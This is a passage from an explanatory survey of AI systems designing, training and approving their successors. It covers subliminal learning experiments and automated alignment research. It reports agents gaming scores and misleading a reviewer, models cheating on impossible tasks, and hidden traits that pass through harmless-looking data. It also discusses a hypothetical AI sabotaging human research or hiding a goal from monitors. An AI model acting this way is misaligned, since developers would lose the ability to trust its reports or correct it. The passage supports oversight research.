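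Yudkowsky also expected AI to help with low-level programming long before it reached human level, as compilers do. Fallenstein suggested keeping a small part of such a system under human control. Users of Milawa, a proof-checking program, can replace its checker with a more powerful one if they first prove that the new one accepts only theorems the old one would have accepted in some form. The part that makes the replacement never changes, so users don't have to prove anything about it each time, and the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. Fallenstein thought this could suit a programming assistant but not an AI acting in the world, because such an AI shouldn't depend on one fixed architecture.

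### Would an AI that can't align its successor build one?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that if an AI can design a more powerful successor but can't control what it will want, the successor threatens the AI for the same reasons that superintelligence threatens people. He concludes that an AI that understood this would refuse to build such a successor.

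He thinks aligning a successor is about as hard for an AI as for people, even though an AI can copy its own training objective exactly. A model trained on that objective may instead learn a goal that only coincided with it during training. In one experiment he describes, an AI was rewarded for opening locked chests but not for collecting keys. The training worlds always had more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When researchers put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

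In the same way, an AI trained to make paper clips might come to care about bending metal. If it trained a better successor with the same objective, the successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to care about casting instead. The factory would make more clips, but the successor would be a disaster from the first AI's point of view. To pass on what it actually cares about, the first AI would have to find that goal among the billions of numbers in its own network, which people can't do either. Even exact copies may not help, because if the goal is "metal that I bend", each copy is a competitor.

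On this account, an AI's behavior depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved version with its own goals.

| Order of the abilities | What the AI does | Apparent danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improving, seeing the risk, aligning | Improves, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improving, aligning, seeing the risk | Improves without stopping | High |
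| Seeing the risk first, then the others in either order | Waits until it has all three | Low |
| Aligning first, then the others in either order | Improves without stopping as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AIs to become able to recognize the risk first, then to improve AI, and only then to align it. Nearly everyone can understand a film about dangerous machines, few people can advance machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore forecasts that AI capabilities will plateau at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way." During the plateau, people would have a fair chance of solving alignment before the AIs did. If alignment turned out to be easier than improvement, people could presumably solve it soon, which would also be good news.

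This supports part of Christiano's argument. A capable AI with settled goals should be cautious about successors, whether or not its goals are good. But there are several ways around this caution. One commenter on an earlier version of Salib's article said that if they were a mind running on a computer, they would happily switch to faster processors or add a calculator, and would use the extra ability to make deeper changes safely. Another suggested temporary copies that delete themselves after finishing a task. Salib replied that improvements this safe are less likely to transform an AI's abilities. That may be true of each improvement alone, but many together could still take an AI well past human level.

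People also fit the theory poorly, since many of them understand the danger and build more powerful AI anyway. Salib attributes this largely to competition. He thinks AIs might cooperate better because there would be few of them at first, and they might be able to inspect each other's code. They could also hold back human researchers by corrupting data and adding bugs. He presents this as a possible protection for humanity, but if developers asked a seed AI for a successor and it deliberately did bad work, that would be a serious failure of fidelity.

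When Salib wrote, GPT-4 could explain these risks but didn't seem very good at machine learning research. Models now do much more of the work on their successors, so the first two abilities may well have arrived in the order he expected. His plateau is harder to test, because models do this work when developers ask them to, and a model that can explain a risk to its own goals doesn't necessarily act to protect them.

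### Aligned with whom?

The dangerous rows in the table are those in which the AI learns to align successors before anything makes it stop. Christiano's argument relies on this ability, but its value to people depends entirely on the first AI's goals.

If the hospital system has a hidden goal of acquiring computing hardware, solving alignment will let it build a much more capable system with the same goal. Before that, it might have held back from building one because the new system might not have shared its goal. Better methods for passing on goals therefore make it more important to judge the first system correctly.

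The first system could build a harmful successor without being malicious. If it values almost everything that people value but gives no weight to privacy, it will have no reason to avoid building a successor with the same flaw. A weak system with this flaw might leave a few medical records unprotected, while a superintelligent one might put a camera in every bedroom to detect illness early. In Christiano's argument, A and people have the same U, so this case can't arise. In practice, people would have to establish that A's values were close enough to their own to stay harmless when a much more powerful system acted on them.

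In an essay from a series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, suggests a less demanding aim. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that current methods aren't fit for making an AI whose long-term goals we would be happy to see it pursue as hard as possible. He instead wants AIs that follow instructions safely and refuse to deceive people or seize power, even when this would serve some goal. Such an AI could have rather strange motives as long as they led to safe behaviour in the situations it actually met, just as a program that classifies pictures of cats can be useful without labelling every picture as people would.

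This makes mistakes in the first system less harmful, but it also changes what passes to the successor. An AI that merely follows instructions has no concern of its own for the town's future, so it may have no reason to check the successor's goals unless somebody tells it to. Developers can tell it to, but they then have to know whether it has carried out that instruction faithfully, which is the original question about the seed AI.

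### Handing over alignment research

In recent years the argument has moved from AIs modifying themselves to AIs doing alignment research. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith argues that people should use the labour of frontier AIs to make AI safer. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) applies this to a system that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, which he calls an "alignment MVP" (after "minimum viable product").

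Building Carlsmith's system should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and once people have it, it can help with the rest. Carlsmith distinguishes using such a system from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the work. Christiano's argument depends on a hand-off, because people don't check B. With Carlsmith's system, people could read the research as it appeared and step in when they saw a problem.

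A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that work isn't really automated if it still needs people, and that developers then couldn't quickly turn a lot of computing power into a lot of research. Carlsmith replied that his analysis would change little if readers assumed an AI that was ready for hand-off.

One can check a piece of work directly or judge whatever produced it, and people usually do both. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob doesn't seem able to invent such a good story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, how much an assessor should trust a safety report written by an AI depends partly on whether the AI could invent a convincing one.

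Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about alignment research that experiments or mathematics can check, because people have a good record of judging ordinary science. Their record is much worse in areas like philosophy, where they can rely on little except thinking. He hopes that AIs can first do a huge amount of experimental work, then use the results to develop better ways of checking the rest. A scheming AI, which secretly seeks power for itself, could sabotage this plan or hold back its best ideas.

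One critic doubted that we could rely so heavily on experiments. The critic had found two figures for how long cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, about one millisecond and about ten. Somebody who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same two figures and conclude that biology is complicated. The critic thought one of the experiments relied on a false assumption and measured something else. Carlsmith answered that an AI could suggest this explanation and people could then test it.

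The critic's reply is the most important one for a seed AI. People can usually check an AI's report that a paper is missing something, but they can't check its report that nothing is missing. Approving a successor is a report of the second kind. If the hospital system finds that its successor plans to divert the budget, it can show people where to look. If it finds no such plan, it has nothing to show them, and they have to rely on its thoroughness and honesty.

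Another critic thought research that makes AI more capable might be easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can ultimately measure capability by revenue, or by how many chips and how much electricity an economy produces, and they can try again after a failure, whereas one alignment failure may be final. Carlsmith basically agreed, and said that slowing work on capabilities is extremely important even if automated alignment research succeeds. In Bostrom's terms, both were worried about a competence gap.

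Bowkis and colleagues raise the strongest challenge, because it doesn't require a malicious AI. They examine a plan in which developers build agents to write code, run experiments and design safety tests, and confirm that the agents aren't scheming. By scheming they mean covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, so an agent can pass this check and still cheat on an occasional task. An agent that learns from human approval also tends to make the mistakes that people miss, so it could want an aligned successor and be wrong about whether it had built one. This undermines step 2 of Christiano's argument but not step 1.

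More research by the same agent may not help. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that a new system is safe, and five studies each give a result that is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is not. If the studies are independent, the odds that it is safe rise to 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. If one agent ran all five and made the same mistake in each, they provide little more evidence than one study, and the team should be only about 75% confident.

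*Anti-Slop Interventions?* describes how this could end. A lab believes its AI has helped it solve alignment, implements the supposed solution and speeds up self-improvement. By the time anyone notices the mistake, if anyone does, it is too late to correct it.

### What would show that trust carries over?

Carlsmith suggests testing generalisation on problems that people can still check. If people can mark physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that the AI would also do well on level 3. Developers could run a similar test by having an AI build a successor weak enough for people to examine thoroughly, then comparing the AI's verdict on the successor with their own.

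They could also test the AI's judgement on many prepared candidates. For example, they might give the hospital system 100 sound successors and 100 with planted flaws. If it approves 95 of the sound ones and 2 of the others, and one real candidate in ten is flawed, then

P(flawed | approved) = (0.1 × 0.02) / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.2%.

Rejecting every planted flaw would be impressive, but it would show only how well the system recognises flaws that people thought of planting. A system with a hidden goal of acquiring computing hardware could reject them all and later approve a successor with the same goal. The developers would need another auditor, preferably one with a different training history, to look for flaws that the first system had a reason to overlook.

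Fallenstein's list of evidence is more demanding. People should understand how the AI does its philosophical reasoning and test it on small versions of the strange problems it might meet later. They should also deliberately give it some bad patterns of reasoning and see whether it rejects them. The AI should be able to find and undo any conclusions it reached by a bad method. Even then, Fallenstein still feared that the real world would be too different from the tests.

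Some newer work looks directly for signs of instability. *Research agenda supervising AIs improving AIs* proposes ways to track changes in a language model's behaviour, and benchmarks for whether a model can train itself and stay stable. *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment* points out that most alignment work doesn't aim for values that survive a system's own reflection on them. It argues that long tasks need an ability to "step back", which could become a serious obstacle to alignment without that aim. A model that behaves well for an hour might therefore need separate tests over weeks of work, including designing a successor.

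Counting whole generations provides little evidence by itself, because there are so few of them. If five in a row keep the right goals, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of failure per generation is below about 45%. Developers could run 300 handovers between small models and, if all of them went well, lower that figure to about 1%. But it would apply only to small models, which may be unable to hide a goal from their predecessors the way a much more capable successor could.

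## What happens when today's AI systems train or study other AI systems?

Researchers have started to test handovers like these between small models. In the simplest experiments, one model writes training data, a program removes everything that looks suspicious, and a second model learns from what is left. The second model can still acquire the first one's preferences.

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published the study in 2026 under a different title. In their terms, the "teacher" model writes the data and the "student" model learns from it. The teacher is a very simple seed AI, and the student is its target AI.

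### A preference hidden in numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment with the language model Qwen2.5-7B:

1. They told the teacher that it loved a particular animal and thought about it all the time.
2. They asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489.
3. A filter threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They kept 10,000 answers.
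4. The student, a fresh copy of the same model that never saw the instruction about the animal, trained on these answers.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Training Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves raised the share of its answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and less reliably in Qwen. Their teacher models also passed on traits, including misaligned behaviour, through numbers, computer code and written reasoning that had nothing to do with those traits.

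Any further training can change what a model says about animals, so these experiments need a control. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained a matching student on numbers from a model without the preference, and counted only the difference between the two students. They also checked that the student hadn't started naming the animal everywhere, for example in answers to arithmetic questions.

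It isn't clear how the numbers carry the preference. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its answers, keeping the same numbers but not their order, the effect became much weaker. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, in proportion to how often the teacher used it, between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in three small models.

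### Why the starting weights matter

One proposed explanation is that a network links unrelated outputs. In a particular model, whatever makes the word "owl" more likely may also make "087" slightly more likely. A teacher model that favors owls then writes 087 a little too often. If a student model has the same link, learning to write 087 more often also makes it favor owls more. A network that started with different weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) would have different links, so 087 might not be linked to owls.

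Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, which *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises roughly as follows: if the teacher and the student start with the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. The argument can be simplified to a few lines.

Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its preference. The student still has the original weights, so its output differs from the teacher's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes a small step to reduce the square of this difference, its weights change by

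s = ηJ<sup>T</sup>Jd,

where η is a small positive number. Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point in the same general direction:

d · s = η|Jd|<sup>2</sup> ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If d came from a training step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, then s increases the student's preference for them too, or at least doesn't reduce it. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers.

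It doesn't work if the student and teacher start with different weights, because their outputs then differ for many other reasons. It also covers only small steps, while real training takes a great many. Nor does it cover a teacher that has only been given an instruction, since that doesn't change the teacher's weights. For that case, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that found that the instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector during training.

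### Does the student have to be a copy of the teacher?

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass preferences between models with different starting weights, which suggested that the models might need the same starting weights. Tang and colleagues tested this with small Pythia models, some of which differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their original training data. They also tried the larger OLMo models, which have a different architecture.

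| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurred in every row, far more often than chance would explain, so a shared starting point isn't necessary, but it makes the effect much larger. The strongest results between different Pythia models also often came after very long training, which damaged the students' ability to write.

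The difference was smaller with another training method, in which the student writes the text itself and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next word. A fondness for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 a different model was a more effective teacher than a version of the student's own model. Developers who read the training text would see only the student's own writing, from which the researchers had already removed any mention of the animal. Part of the signal came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names. Excluding these names from training greatly reduced the effect but didn't always eliminate it.

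Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a robust effect. They used LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a limited correction to them. The student mentioned wolves only 1% of the time with a very small correction, 50.4% with a medium-sized one, and about 10% with a very large one. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the weights of a much smaller model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. Still, the effect varies a great deal, and Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1, or for dolphins in Qwen.

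### Ten generations of owls

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to a chain of models. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to choose owls when asked about animals. They then trained a second copy on numbers the first generated, a third on numbers from the second, and so on for ten generations. Each generation began as a fresh copy of the original model and learned only from digits and punctuation.

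The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer. Across three such chains, the rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and to 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. If every step had lost as large a share as the first, the tenth generation would have been at

0.556<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.3%.

The trait therefore faded much more slowly than the first step would suggest, although it did fade. This is mildly encouraging for anyone worried about value drift. But in a real series of models, each generation might build on the last one's weights, and the researchers don't know whether the trait would then grow. They also chose two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of those teachers' answers passed the filter.

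Their other finding matters more to an assessor, because it shows that a model can pass every test for a trait it still has, simply because the test conversations start differently from the training ones. They had trained every generation with Qwen's usual system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of each conversation. When they removed it, the tenth generation didn't mention owls once in 180 answers. But on all 20 questions, its internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers' did. When they added the tenth generation's average difference to the original model's activity, that model mentioned owls in about 19% of its answers, even without the system prompt.

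### What an inspector can miss

Thompson showed that a compiler can pass on a flaw that leaves no trace in the source code. "Subliminal Learning" shows that a model can pass on a trait through training data that appears harmless. The teacher model was only asked to continue lists of numbers, but training on those lists changed the student's preferences. Even a seed AI with perfect fidelity could therefore give its target a flaw that neither it nor its developers have detected.

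Suppose the hospital system with a hidden goal of obtaining computing hardware writes a million practice problems about scheduling appointments. Reviewers could read them all and find every answer correct and no mention of hardware. If the next system starts with the same weights and learns from these problems, it may still acquire the same goal. Most of the experiments are about favourite animals, and nobody has shown this effect for a complicated long-term goal. But *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and Fan, 2026) studied a more worrying trait and found malicious responses passing to the student model at a rate of 29.55% before any intervention.

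The developers could ask the new system directly about its preferences, but they might ask about the wrong preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's own trait can miss part of the effect. In the experiments by Nief and colleagues, students of wolf-loving teachers often said their favourite animal was a wolverine.

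How much of a preference a teacher passes on can also depend on how the teacher was trained, even when the preference is equally strong. Tang and colleagues gave some teachers a preference for bears by training them on invented documents. When the statements about bears came at the start of each document rather than the end, the teachers' preference was about as strong, but they passed on much less of it. To predict what the target will learn, developers would need to know how the seed AI was trained as well as what it wrote.

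Developers could get some protection by choosing a seed AI from a model family unrelated to the target's, because the two would have different starting points. Wheeler's second compiler offered similar protection. This wouldn't protect developers from a seed AI that deliberately put its goals into the wording of ordinary text.

### Removing a trait that nobody has identified

Evidence is mixed on whether developers can break the signal by rewording the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing destroys it. But when Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions in their data for *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, students still acquired the teacher's preference in many cases.

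They had more success with a method they call liminal training. The student minimises

task error + λ × difference from the original model's predictions.

λ stays at its full value for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. This keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training, which seems to be when it matters most, since applying the same pressure late worked less well.

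They tested this on worked answers to school math problems, written by teacher models that favored various animals. Averaged over five models, ordinary training raised the probability that the student would name the teacher's favorite animal by 3.32 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.85. The students' math scores improved by 22.2 points with liminal training, almost as much as the 23.0 points from ordinary training, though one model's gain was more than seven points smaller. Developers can use this method without knowing what the trait is. But because it pulls the student towards the original model, it can't remove a flaw that the original model already has.

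Egan and colleagues try to find the hidden trait itself. Their method, STIFLE, has the teacher write several datasets, each on a different task. Developers train a separate copy of the original model on each dataset and compare how the weights change. A hidden trait causes a small change that is nearly the same across tasks, while a useful skill changes the weights a lot for some tasks and very little for others.

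The method averages the changes and then divides by their variance. Suppose a skill changes the weights by 10 units on average, with a variance of 25, while the trait changes them by 1 unit, with a variance of 0.01. The skill's average change is ten times larger than the trait's. After division, the skill's value is 10/25 = 0.4 and the trait's is 1/0.01 = 100, so the trait's is 250 times larger.

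Developers can amplify the resulting direction until the model mentions the trait in answers about other topics, and then remove the direction. Egan and colleagues created seven new tasks for this and recovered the teacher models' favourite animals without using any information about what they were. Removing the preference hardly affected how well the student models did the tasks.

The method always finds some direction, so people still have to work out whether that direction represents a trait or a skill. It can also fail if the trait transfers unevenly or is useful for the tasks. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait which transfers unevenly isn't much of a threat, because the student won't show it reliably. That seems right for a political bias, but less so for the hospital system, which would need to divert its budget only once.

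### AI that fixes faults in other AI

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* gave AI agents the job of changing another model's values, which the teachers in the experiments above weren't trying to do. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five, each trying to correct one fault in a small open model.

The ten faults were:

- agreeing with a user's mistaken belief
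- complying with a harmful request in disguise
- obeying instructions hidden in a document
- taking harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage
- saying something it knows to be false
- making claims that its source doesn't support
- letting a person's demographic group influence what it writes
- revealing private information
- exploiting a flawed measure of success
- hiding its uncertainty

Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, and submitted its code to an automated monitor for approval. It then trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. Agents could see one another's results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

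For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

If a model was honest in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, it closed half of the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark scores (the nth root of the product of n scores). A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would get zero, while an ordinary average would give it 60%. The evaluators also rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

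The agents made progress on all ten faults. Models trained with their leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. In Petri's longer simulated conversations, the trained models did better in almost every comparison. This is good evidence that the agents can do a well-defined job competently, but they reduced the faults without eliminating them. In two single runs on agreeing with users, the teams closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

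The training data couldn't come from the agent or from any larger model. This rule was meant to ensure that any gain came from the method, but it also blocked the most obvious route for subliminal learning. About three quarters of the methods used text that the small model had written itself.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each, and the study team implemented the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

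The paper doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored. Researchers would normally notice that a method had failed on one benchmark, adjust it and try again. Being able to do so matters especially when a single failure reduces the whole score to zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. The 28 people may also not have been the strongest researchers in the field.

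Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. This suggests they need little guidance once somebody has chosen the benchmarks.

### Training a stronger model

In the experiment closest to a real seed AI, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had some alignment training but lacked most of what Anthropic normally provides. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method.

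In about 60 hours, a weaker model tried more than 50 ways to improve a stronger model's alignment. The best used only about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. So a weaker model can improve how a stronger one behaves, at least when it can measure the behaviour after every attempt.

The score is weaker evidence about the stronger model's values, because Sonnet 5 used Petri to choose its data and the final score came from the same kind of test. The evaluators rejected solutions that made the model more likely to recognise tests, which removes one easy way to succeed without improving its goals. But they didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they would probably have missed a fault outside the list of ten.

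### When the agents cheated

The main study also produced some evidence about fidelity. After each run, a monitor read the agents' records and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. In ten it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. None of these attempts became a method that the study reported.

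The true rate of cheating may be higher. The monitor that confirmed the cheating was Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, so it may have overlooked cheating that the agents treated as acceptable. If it caught only half the cases, the rate was nearly 5%. The agents also weren't trying hard to avoid detection, whereas a seed AI with a hidden goal would be.

In late 2025, researchers found that rewarding a model for cheating during training also made it undermine safety research. Developers who train the next automated researcher on the current one's successful work should therefore remove even trivial cheating from that work, such as submitting the same method twice, which does little harm by itself.

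### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. No benchmark could measure this kind of work. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model was built for. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

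The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier research, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People helped only with practical matters, such as fixing a bug in the agents' software, extending the deadline and asking for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 colleagues who had answered a question about this in advance expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

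But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human researchers, then abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

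Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw most of the same problems. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The researchers acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could have influenced the design. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

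Both studies used Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain why it did so well in one and so badly in the other. The agents that corrected faults received a reliable score after every attempt, so they could try about 150 methods and keep the best. The agents that wrote papers had to judge whether an idea was promising and when they had enough evidence. The studies also differed in other ways, such as the number of agents working together, but the results are what we would expect if AI is much better at tasks with a clear measure of success than at tasks that require judgment.

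A seed AI with these abilities could probably make a hospital's AI system schedule appointments faster, but it would be much less dependable at deciding whether a year of good behaviour was enough to trust that system with the budget.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better. Subsidiary agents invented or misreported something on five occasions, but the main agent caught it each time. The main agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, when to seek reviews and how many pages to write, and seemed to lose track of them as the days passed. A seed AI that behaved this way might honestly report the safety tests it ran but forget to run others.

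## How do AI developers assess models that help to build their successors?

At AI companies, models now do much of the engineering needed to build later models, while people still choose most of the goals. This fits the experiments with Opus 4.8, in which agents did well when they had a score to improve and badly when they had to judge their own progress.

### How much of the work AI does

The main figures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, cover four parts of the work:

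| What Anthropic measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of newly merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Speed-up of a program that trains a small model | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
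| How often Claude suggested a better next step than a researcher had taken | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

The last two results need careful interpretation. How much anyone can speed up a program depends on how slow it was at the start, so the 52-fold result doesn't predict the speedup on real training runs. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times faster. The comparison of next steps used 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a wrong turn. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time.

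Anthropic also found that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which it says almost certainly overstates the real gain. A discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a researcher writing in a personal capacity, suggests one reason. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, nothing can speed up the other half, and every result needs a fixed amount of both. Even instant coding would then only double the number of results, because

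1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2,

and the amount of code would double too. If people are writing eight times as much, either other work took up no more than an eighth of their time, or much of the new code is for things they wouldn't have bothered with before. One participant described the second case. Their team could test more product ideas, but it found good ones about as often as before.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's AI research on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude "collaborates" when it does large pieces of work under close direction, and "leads" when it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February,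 and at least collaborated on more than 90%. At the top level, an AI would notice a problem, work out a solution, test it and put it into use without help. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic found no work at that level.

OpenAI gave a similar account the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026), which says that its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Over six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed somebody to step in at least once.

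### An outside estimate

METR, a donation-funded nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

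Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

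METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but was very uncertain about that share. If the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the strongest internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Both figures could be right. If a twelvefold speed-up applied to 55% of the work and the rest took as long as ever, the whole would go about twice as fast:

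1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.

But these were informal polls and interviews, and people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

All these measurements concern competence. They show that current models are already effective builders when given a clear task, but they contain almost no information about whether the models would put anything unrequested into a successor.

AI also produced some of the evidence. A Claude model decided which coding sessions had succeeded and whose next step was better, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge its agents' success. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged. In a test on past incidents, it would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible, so it is useful. But if Claude tends to overlook some kind of mistake, it can make that mistake when writing code and miss it when reviewing. Business Today's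 *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists AI evaluation of AI-generated work among the risks that Anthropic acknowledges.

### System cards

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes the tests they gave it. The card can cover both the model's ability to do AI research and its tendency to misbehave, and the two sets of results need to be read separately.

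The Claude Opus 4.7 system card describes a survey in which 130 Anthropic employees estimated how much more they got done with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic thought was somewhat too high. The survey is evidence about competence, while the finding that Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks is evidence about fidelity. A developer deciding whether to trust such a model to write a successor's training data would learn more from the cheating rate, although even that is little help in assessing a model with a long-term plan.

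System cards also include estimates of how much Anthropic's overall progress has sped up, rather than how much more each employee gets done. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi cites estimates of at least 1.5 times from the Claude Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7 times from the card for a Haiku model. METR estimated 1.9 times using data that included more internal models.

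Those internal models are a problem for this way of assessing builders, because a developer publishes a system card when it releases a model to the public. By then, its researchers may have used the model for months and may have partly built its successor. Much of the acceleration that METR measured came from unreleased Anthropic models, three of which had finished training between July and October.

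Release rules have a similar gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company deploys externally, but it covers models used internally only "in some cases", when a model might get around oversight. That condition describes the most worrying kind of builder, but it applies only if the developer suspects that a model might evade oversight, and a model that is good at evading oversight gives the developer less reason to suspect it.

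### A release that failed on fidelity

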